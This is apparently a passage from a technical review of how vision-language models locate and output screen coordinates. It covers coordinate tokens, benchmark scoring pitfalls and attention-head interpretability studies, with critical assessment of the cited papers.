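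The paper reports results by benchmark, not by resolution. It takes the larger gains on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots are larger than those used in training, as a sign that RULER helps with unfamiliar resolutions. But that benchmark also covers professional desktop software, which the models had not seen in training, and its low scores leave more room to improve. RULER removed only 4% of the fine-tuned model's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 7% on each of the other two benchmarks, so the case for a special benefit at high resolution is weak. The stated maximum image size for fine-tuning, 50,176 pixels, may be a misprint, because it would leave only 64 visual tokens per screenshot, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

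It is also unclear whether the models use the marks as intended. If the addition is the hard part, closer marks should help because they leave less to add, but changing the interval between marks made no consistent difference. A direct test would add 100 to every mark's value while leaving the image unchanged. If the predicted coordinates also rose by 100, the model would be copying from the marks.

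### Dedicated and position-based coordinate tokens

In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 coordinate tokens to a model whose language model has about four billion parameters. They trained one version that writes its answer from left to right and a diffusion version that fills in several tokens at once. When they replaced the coordinate tokens with written numbers, the average score fell from 73.0 to 71.6 in the left-to-right version and from 61.7 to 56.0 in the diffusion version. The diffusion version's score probably fell more because the digits of a number depend on one another, so choosing them simultaneously is risky.

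The language model in *GroundAnything* uses one-dimensional position indices, yet the left-to-right version scored 65.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro and the diffusion version 76.0%. A language model evidently doesn't need two-dimensional indices to write accurate coordinates. Yu and colleagues also measured 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so low scores on this benchmark reflect the limits of smaller models rather than of VLMs in general.

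A coordinate token normally starts with no relation to the encoder's sense of place, and training has to establish one. Liu and colleagues build that relation in. When their model reads a point (x, y), it looks up the four nearest entries in the encoder's position table P, averages them according to distance, and maps the result into the language model:

e(x, y) = W · interpolate(P, x, y) + b,

where W and b are learned. The point (0.781, 0.278) thus gets nearly the same position vector as an image patch at that location. To write a point, the model doesn't choose from a vocabulary at all. A small network predicts x and y directly as decimals, so each point takes one step. The 9B version produced 23.3 points per second, about eight times as many as the fastest comparable model that writes digits.

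Liu and colleagues argue that the position table is the best basis for these tokens. They let a model mix the table's vectors with image features and a generic sine-wave encoding, and the table contributed over 97% of the mixture's magnitude. This shows that the model relied mainly on the table, but not how accurate it would have been with either of the other sources alone. Also, the token's vector matters only when the model reads a point back, for example to continue a path. For a single click, the small output network produces the answer.

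The overall scores don't isolate the effect of the encoding either, since the model was also trained on about 12 million examples. Across nine benchmarks, the 9B model averaged 74.2, compared with 64.1 for the model it started from, but two benchmarks account for 98% of that gain. On one of them, VABench-Point, the starting model scored only 13.2. In another model family, RoboBrain, the 8B model scored 9.6 on this benchmark and the 4B model scored 45.8. A larger model that scores so far below a smaller one from the same family may be struggling with the answer format rather than with seeing the target.

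### ScreenHaystack: where on the screen models fail

If a model converts positions into coordinates reliably, it should be able to click the same icon anywhere on the screen. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting three kinds of icon into ten screenshots of 3360×1924 pixels. They placed each kind in every cell of a 40×40 grid, which makes 48,000 tests per model. They use the term "blind zones" for the regions where a model often fails.

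To check whether these zones matter for real targets, they took the worst 20% of cells for each model and compared ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside those cells. The table's accuracy on inserted icons is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Inserted icons | Cells below 80% accuracy | Real targets outside zones | Real targets inside zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
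| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 46% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 63% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

Every model did worse inside its own zones, but location doesn't explain the whole gap. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap is 16.1 points overall, but 9.9 for icons and 7.1 for text. Roughly half of this model's overall gap comes from the mix of targets, because icons are harder and make up about half of the targets inside the zones but a third of those outside.

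Li and colleagues got better evidence by shifting whole screenshots so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite one. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that kept a target on the same side of the zone's boundary changed accuracy by less than one point.

The boundaries between visual tokens don't explain the zones. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.0% on targets near a token boundary and 54.1% on others, but the 32B model scored slightly higher near boundaries. Uneven training data is a more promising explanation. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B without targets from certain columns, it still scored 94.4% on the whole screen, and without targets from certain rows it scored 95.3%. Without targets from a region defined by both coordinates, it scored 77.4%. If the model worked out the two coordinates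 separately, it could have learned each from targets elsewhere on the screen. The lower score suggests that it partly learns them as pairs, although the sizes of the missing regions also affect the comparison.

Adding training examples in the blind zones raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy to 61.5%, compared with 60.4% for the same number of examples placed at random. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset had already raised it from 50.3% to 59.5%.

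Qwen3-VL-32B did far worse than the 8B model on the inserted icons, although its icons were larger and it did at least as well on real targets. A possible explanation, though a speculative one, is a mismatch in coordinate scales. The prompt gave the image's size in pixels, while Qwen3-VL normally answers on a 0–1000 scale. If the 32B model sometimes answered in pixels and the scoring software treated those numbers as 0–1000 values, part of the screen would look like a blind zone. Errors in a shared direction would support this explanation, but Li and colleagues report that check only for the 8B model, whose errors inside the zones had no common direction.

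### Whether the format changes more than the final step

A model might represent a position the same way internally, whatever the output format, and convert it to that format only at the end. Some results fit this view. Liu and colleagues gave coordinates their own feed-forward networks in the top eight layers of the 4B model and left the lower layers shared. This raised the average grounding score from 65.3 to 67.8, which is consistent with much of the conversion happening late.

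But training on a format can also affect other answers. Without the separate networks, the model scored 43.8 instead of 56.1 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, partly because it wrote coordinates for questions that needed a different kind of answer.

These comparisons measure only final scores, so they can't show what the internal vectors contain, but activation patching could. A researcher would run a model that answers on the 0–1000 scale on both versions of the example screenshot, with and without the token cap. At a layer where the model has found the target but not yet started its answer, they would copy the vector at the end of the prompt from the smaller version's run into the larger version's. If that vector stores a fraction of the image's width, the answer should still be 781. If it stores a count of visual tokens, the answer should move to about 532, because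 36.7 columns is 53% of the larger version's 69, and the change would show in the first digit.

Repeating the test on a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer in pixels would show whether the answer format had changed the stored quantity. If both copies stored a fraction, the format would affect only how the model converts that fraction into output numbers.

### When scores in different formats mislead

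A localization score depends on the software that interprets the answer as well as on the model. If that software doesn't convert Qwen2.5-VL's answer back to the original screenshot's coordinates, (1509, 303) lands nine pixels too far right, which misses a small icon but hits most buttons. With the 1,280-token cap, the same mistake puts the click 472 pixels too far left. An experimenter who lowered the token limit would see accuracy drop sharply and might blame resolution, even though the model located the target correctly both times.

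The rule for counting a hit can also favour one format. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical software, requires a written point to fall inside the target's box. A model that points to patches gets a tolerance region around its answer and scores a hit if that region touches the box. A margin of 14 pixels, for example, would turn a 16-pixel icon into a 44-pixel target with more than seven times the area. Patches are coarse, so the allowance is understandable, but it makes the two kinds of score hard to compare.

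Rounding coordinates can lower box scores. On a 3840×2160 screen, one step of the 0–1000 scale is 3.8 pixels wide and 2.2 pixels high. Rounding alone can reduce the IoU of a perfectly located 30×30-pixel box to 0.81, below a threshold of 0.9.

Published scores for the same benchmark may differ for such reasons. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues measured 50.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while Yu and colleagues measured 56.7% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. For Kimi-K2.6, Yu and colleagues report 52.4% on ScreenSpot-V2 but only 6.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They mark both figures as uncertain because the prompt or scoring procedure may not have suited the model.

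A fair comparison converts every answer to pixels of the original file, uses the same rule to decide what counts as a hit, and counts unreadable answers separately from wrong locations. Plotting the errors also helps distinguish random misses, which scatter around the target, from a scaling mistake, which moves every answer towards or away from the upper left corner by an amount that grows with the target's distance from that corner.

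## Do attention heads found in one model work in another?

Most VLMs tested so far have a small set of attention heads that attend to the object named in the text, but researchers have so far shown the head numbers to carry over from one model to another only when both are built on the same language model. In those cases they carry over well, even when one model uses tiles and the other uses native dynamic resolution.

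### Localization heads in ten models

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched for localization heads in ten VLMs with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. For each head, they recorded how much attention the last text token gives to each visual token and applied two criteria.

The attention sum is a head's total attention on the image. Kang and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, a set of COCO photographs with phrases that each identify one object. Most heads attend little to the image, so the researchers kept only heads whose average was above a cutoff (0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B).

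Spatial entropy measures how scattered that attention is. The method arranges a head's attention on the token grid, keeps the tokens above the mean and groups neighbouring ones into clusters. If cluster i contains a share pᵢ of the kept tokens, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

A single cluster has an entropy of 0, and four clusters of equal size have an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. For each example, the researchers picked the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those above the cutoff, then ranked all heads by how often they were picked. Heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 ranked highest in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Higher-ranked heads also matched the object's outline better, even though the ranking uses no information about the object's location.

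To locate an object, the method adds the smoothed attention maps of the top three heads and draws a box around the high-attention region. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 86.5% of the boxes on RefCOCO's validation set were correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Shikra-7B, which was fine-tuned to output box coordinates, reached 87.0%. The smallest model in the study, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, reached 73.2%.

LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 87.2% with both criteria, but 23.9% with the attention sum alone and 31.3% with entropy alone. Choosing the best three heads separately for each image lowered the score to 67.4%, because a head's attention can cluster neatly on the wrong object. Heads that do well across many images are more reliable.

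These ten models provide little evidence about image handling, because none of them appears to use tiles or native dynamic resolution. LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and Yi-VL resize every image to a fixed square. DeepSeek-VL and Mini-Gemini add a high-resolution encoder but still give the language model one fixed grid, and the InternVL version predates that family's use of tiles. The entropy calculation also assumes a single square grid, so it would need to be changed for models that take a thumbnail and tiles as input.

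Kang and colleagues also selected the heads separately in each model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Layer 14, head 24 in LLaVA-1.5 therefore has no natural counterpart in a separately pretrained language model.

### Visual retrieval heads in eleven models

Kang and colleagues didn't test whether a model's answers depend on these heads. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, tested this dependence by switching heads off. They score a head h by the attention it sends to the correct object while the model writes the object's box:

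score(h) = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{t in Q} Σ_{j in K} α_h(t, j),

where Q contains the answer tokens, K the visual tokens that overlap the correct box, and α_h the attention weights. They call the top 20 heads visual retrieval heads. Twenty heads are 1.7–2.6% of all heads in the four models they studied most closely.

The researchers tested eleven models that use eight kinds of language model between them, this time including all three ways of handling image size. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO for six of the eleven.

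| Model | Image handling | All heads | 20 random heads off | Top 20 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 10B | fixed grid | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | tiles | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | tiles | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | tiles | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | native | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | native | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |

This is strong evidence that a few heads matter greatly for producing boxes in very different models. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's failures were valid boxes in the wrong place, so the model could still follow the answer format. Switching off localization heads selected with Kang and colleagues' method did much less damage. Evidently, a head can outline an object well without being one of the heads the model depends on most.

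The visual retrieval heads matter for tasks other than writing boxes. Turning off the top 20 lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on CV-Bench from 75.1 to 53.3, compared with 71.9 for random heads. This seems to conflict with *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, which found that boxes and spatial relations share few important heads. But many of the questions in these tests aren't about how two objects relate. For example, the part of Spatial457 that Park and colleagues used is about single objects, and their part of SpatialRGPT is about object size. CV-Bench does cover relations, but mixes them with counting and depth.

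### Switching off one model's heads in another

Park and colleagues next took the top 20 heads from one model and switched off the heads with the same numbers in another model built on the same language model. In all three pairs they tested, this did far more damage than switching off random heads.

Two of the pairs combine a Qwen model with an InternVL model that uses the same language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both use Qwen2.5-7B, and their published lists for RefCOCO share 15 of 20 heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both use Qwen3-8B, and their lists share 18. By chance, either pair would share less than one head on average.

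The third pair is Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which both build on Llama 3.

| Heads switched off | Magma-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 85.8 |
| 20 random heads | 64.0 | 77.8 |
| The model's own top 20 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| The other model's top 20 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

This pair extends the result beyond the Qwen language models, although it is unclear how much the two models differ in how they handle images. Magma's score of 0.0% may mean that it stopped writing readable boxes, since misplaced boxes are occasionally right by luck. Park and colleagues separated format errors from misplaced boxes only for Qwen2.5-VL.

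Most of the top heads are the same in the paired Qwen and InternVL models, even though the models process images differently. The Qwen models use native dynamic resolution and M-RoPE, while the InternVL models use tiles, a thumbnail and one-dimensional positions. Their encoders, connectors and training also differ. The pairs are therefore strong evidence that differences in resolution handling don't by themselves prevent heads from transferring. If a list of heads from LLaVA-1.5 fails in Qwen2.5-VL, the different language model is enough to explain the failure. Attention sinks follow a similar pattern, since the components that mark them also come from the language model.

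However, switching off a head shows only that the model depends on it, not how the head works. A head might find the object through M-RoPE indices in Qwen3-VL and through the order of the sequence in InternVL3.5. The test photographs were also small. A 640×480 COCO photograph takes 391 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, so the results may not hold for a screenshot with thousands of tokens.

### How the choice of score changes the heads

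The heads that count as important also depend on how researchers look for them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, changed the search method while keeping the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the same. Like Park and colleagues, they measured how much attention each head sends to a known target region. They then varied three choices:

- the question, which either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.")
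- the tokens whose attention they measured, which were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the answer
- the images, which were strips of either comic panels or COCO photographs

Varying the images, the question and the tokens whose attention was measured, in every combination, gave twelve sets of 100 heads. Searches on two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 heads, so each search was stable. Changing the images left a median of 84 shared heads, changing the question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49.

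Which heads a study identifies can depend more on its method than on the model. One published method uses questions about positions and measures attention from the last token, while another method uses prompts that name objects and measures attention from the question. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 20 heads from these two methods had only two in common. Park and colleagues, using a single method, found 18 shared heads in two different models. Two papers may therefore report different heads because they scored them differently, even if the models work alike.

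### Testing whether the model needs the heads

To test necessity, Kadir and Sonntag asked which of four things a photograph showed and blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image. They ran the same test with a photograph that matched none of the options. With c for the correct letter, the score is

necessity = [P(c) − P_blocked(c)] for the matching photograph − [P(c) − P_blocked(c)] for the other one.

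They compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. The two sets that used object names and attention from the question had necessity scores of 0.116 and 0.126. The average for 250 random sets was within 0.002 of zero, and none scored as high as the discovered sets. No set based on the last prompt token did better than its random sets.

This result is a reason to test localization heads, because Kang and colleagues also measured attention from the last text token. It is not evidence against those heads, since Kang and colleagues also used spatial entropy to select them and this study did not.

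Blocking even the most necessary sets of 100 heads from the image lowered the average probability of the correct letter only from 0.995 to about 0.88. Park and colleagues ruined most of the same model's bounding boxes by blocking only 20 heads. The two studies blocked heads in different ways, but the contrast fits the earlier removal experiments, in which models could name an object from partial information more easily than they could place a box around it.

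In a second test, each image was a 2×2 grid of photographs, and the researchers hid either the relevant photograph or another one from the chosen heads. All eight sets of heads based on the question or answer tokens passed, with 25–53% of the largest possible effect. The sets based on the last token reached at most 1%. This links the heads to a particular region of the image, although the question was still about what was shown, not where.

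Kadir and Sonntag also tried steering, which forces heads to attend to a chosen photograph in the grid. Steering the discovered heads worked no better than steering random heads from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, where zero means no effect, so comparing against only one random set could make almost any method look good or bad.

Kadir and Sonntag criticize Park and colleagues for using only one random set of heads as a control. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for tests that switch heads off than for steering. In Kadir and Sonntag's own necessity test, results varied little across random sets of 100 heads, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

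A more serious problem is that Park and colleagues switched off the heads completely, including their attention to text. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked one of the sets of heads they had found from attending to text, the probability of the correct answer to a question that needed no image fell by 0.645. Part of the collapse in Park and colleagues' tests could therefore come from lost text processing. Repeating the cross-model test while blocking only the heads' attention to the image would show whether it does.

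The necessity result also held in other models, including Gemma 4, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5-14B, when the researchers searched for the heads separately in each one. This suggests that many models have such heads, but it doesn't test whether the same head numbers work across models.

### LatentLens: a tool can fail where the tokens are similar

Apparent differences between models can also come from the tool used to read their internal vectors. *LatentLens*, by Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), describes a visual token by searching about three million captions for words with similar internal vectors. An older method, EmbeddingLens, compares the token only with the language model's input vocabulary. GPT-5 then judges whether any of the five closest matches fits that part of the image or something else in the image.

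Krojer and colleagues combined three encoders with three language models and trained only the connector. With EmbeddingLens, 34–62% of visual tokens had a fitting description when the language model was OLMo, but less than 20% did with Qwen2. With LatentLens, the figure was usually 60–85% across all nine combinations. A researcher using only EmbeddingLens might have concluded that Qwen2 processes visual tokens in a very different form.

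They then applied LatentLens to six released models and averaged the results over layers.

| Model | Image handling | Visual tokens with a fitting description |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | tiles | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | tiles | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | fixed grid; native | 55–62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B | tiles; native | 33–35% |

Image handling doesn't explain this pattern. Tiled models are at both ends of the table, and each of the two lower rows pairs Qwen's native resolution with a different scheme.

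The language model doesn't fully explain the difference in scores either. Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to OLMo, but the two Molmo versions they tested are built on Qwen2. Molmo-7B-D has the same language model as Qwen2-VL-7B, yet scores at least 24 points higher. Training and token size are possible reasons. The judge was given each token with its eight neighbours. When tokens are larger, this area covers more of the picture, which gives more chances for a match.

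LatentLens also reveals little about location. A token described as "clock" may contain no usable information about where the clock is. The paper also does not test whether these descriptions predict the models' answers.

### What else differs between two models

Models that handle image size differently, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, usually also differ in their language model, its depth, the vision encoder, the connector and the training. Training may especially affect attention heads, because a model trained on few bounding boxes may lack heads specialized for writing them.

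The table shows how these differences combine in three comparisons.

| Models compared | Language model and depth | Encoder | Connector | Training | Image handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | same | different | different | different | different |
| InternVL3-8B, InternVL3.5-8B | different | same type | same type | different | same |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-8B | different | different | different | different | different |

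The first two rows are more informative than the third because they keep an important factor constant. InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 have different head numbers, but their visual retrieval heads lie at similar relative depths, in layers 14–20 of 28 and 17–24 of 36. Using activation patching, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found InternVL3.5's main causal heads in nearly the same layers, so the two methods give roughly the same depth. LLaVA-1.5's heads come earlier, but the third row lists five possible reasons for this besides image handling.

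### Three designs, from most to least controlled

The most controlled design keeps a model's weights fixed and changes only its visual configuration, as in the tests at configuration boundaries. However, a model supports only some configurations, and a configuration may cause errors simply because it was rare in training.

This test would take little compute for heads, because Park and colleagues found that five to ten examples recover nearly the same top heads as 200 do. They also ran the search on InternVL3-8B with inputs of 256 and 3,328 visual tokens, but reported only the memory and time it took. Comparing the top heads at the two input sizes would show directly whether tiling changes them.

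The next best design is to train several models with the same recipe and one deliberate change. This allows researchers to compare schemes that no single trained model supports, but it takes more compute, and two training runs may differ by chance. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, for example, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with four encoders, each with and without two-dimensional RoPE in the language model's attention. They kept the language model and training data the same and resized all images to 256×256 pixels.

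The table shows accuracy in percent, first without and then with two-dimensional RoPE. In VSR, the model judges whether a statement about a spatial relation is true, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Encoder | VSR | CV-Bench, 2D part | GQA | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 → 57.2 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 33.2 → 34.4 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 54.9 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 25.6 → 38.4 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
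| SigLIP 2 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 24.0 → 34.6 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 32.5 → 32.3 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

Two-dimensional RoPE raised the VSR score and lowered the counting score with every encoder. Alam and colleagues call its effects mixed, which is true overall, but the agreement across encoders on these two benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation. An experimenter who had tested only one of the two would have called the change helpful or harmful depending on which one they used.

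The paper also concludes that the encoder strongly affects spatial performance and that AIMv2, which learned partly by generating image content, gives the most consistent gains over CLIP. Its results support this only for counting. Without two-dimensional RoPE, AIMv2 beat CLIP by 27 points on CountBenchQA but by less than half a point on VSR and on another counting benchmark, and it did worse on the remaining four. The paper also states that AIMv2 had the best CV-Bench score among the LLaVA versions, but the CLIP version scored higher.

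The study has other weaknesses as a test of how a single change affects a model. The encoders differ in training data as well as training method, so swapping them changes several things at once. The CLIP baseline scored only 33.2 on GQA, about half the 62.0 in the original LLaVA-1.5 paper, which suggests that the models were poorly trained or that the scoring was different. The paper reports only one score per version, so readers can't tell how much scores vary by chance between training runs.

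Alam and colleagues measured accuracy but did not study attention heads, and they name image resolution as a factor still to test. Their design could be used to study both. All eight versions start from the same language model, so their head numbers should be comparable. Researchers could train three more versions, one with a fixed grid, one with tiles and a thumbnail, and one with native dynamic resolution, then switch off each version's top heads in the other two. If the heads transferred as well as they do between Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, changing how the model handles images would not be enough to move localization to other heads.

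Running the same experiment on different model families gives the least control, but it is still the best test of generality when the results agree, because a result that holds across so many differences is unlikely to depend on any one of them. For example, box accuracy collapsed in all eleven of Park and colleagues' models. When the results disagree, as they did in the patching study with three coloured squares, researchers can't identify the cause from this design. Choosing families that share a language model narrows the possible causes and takes little extra work, since suitable pairs of open models already exist.
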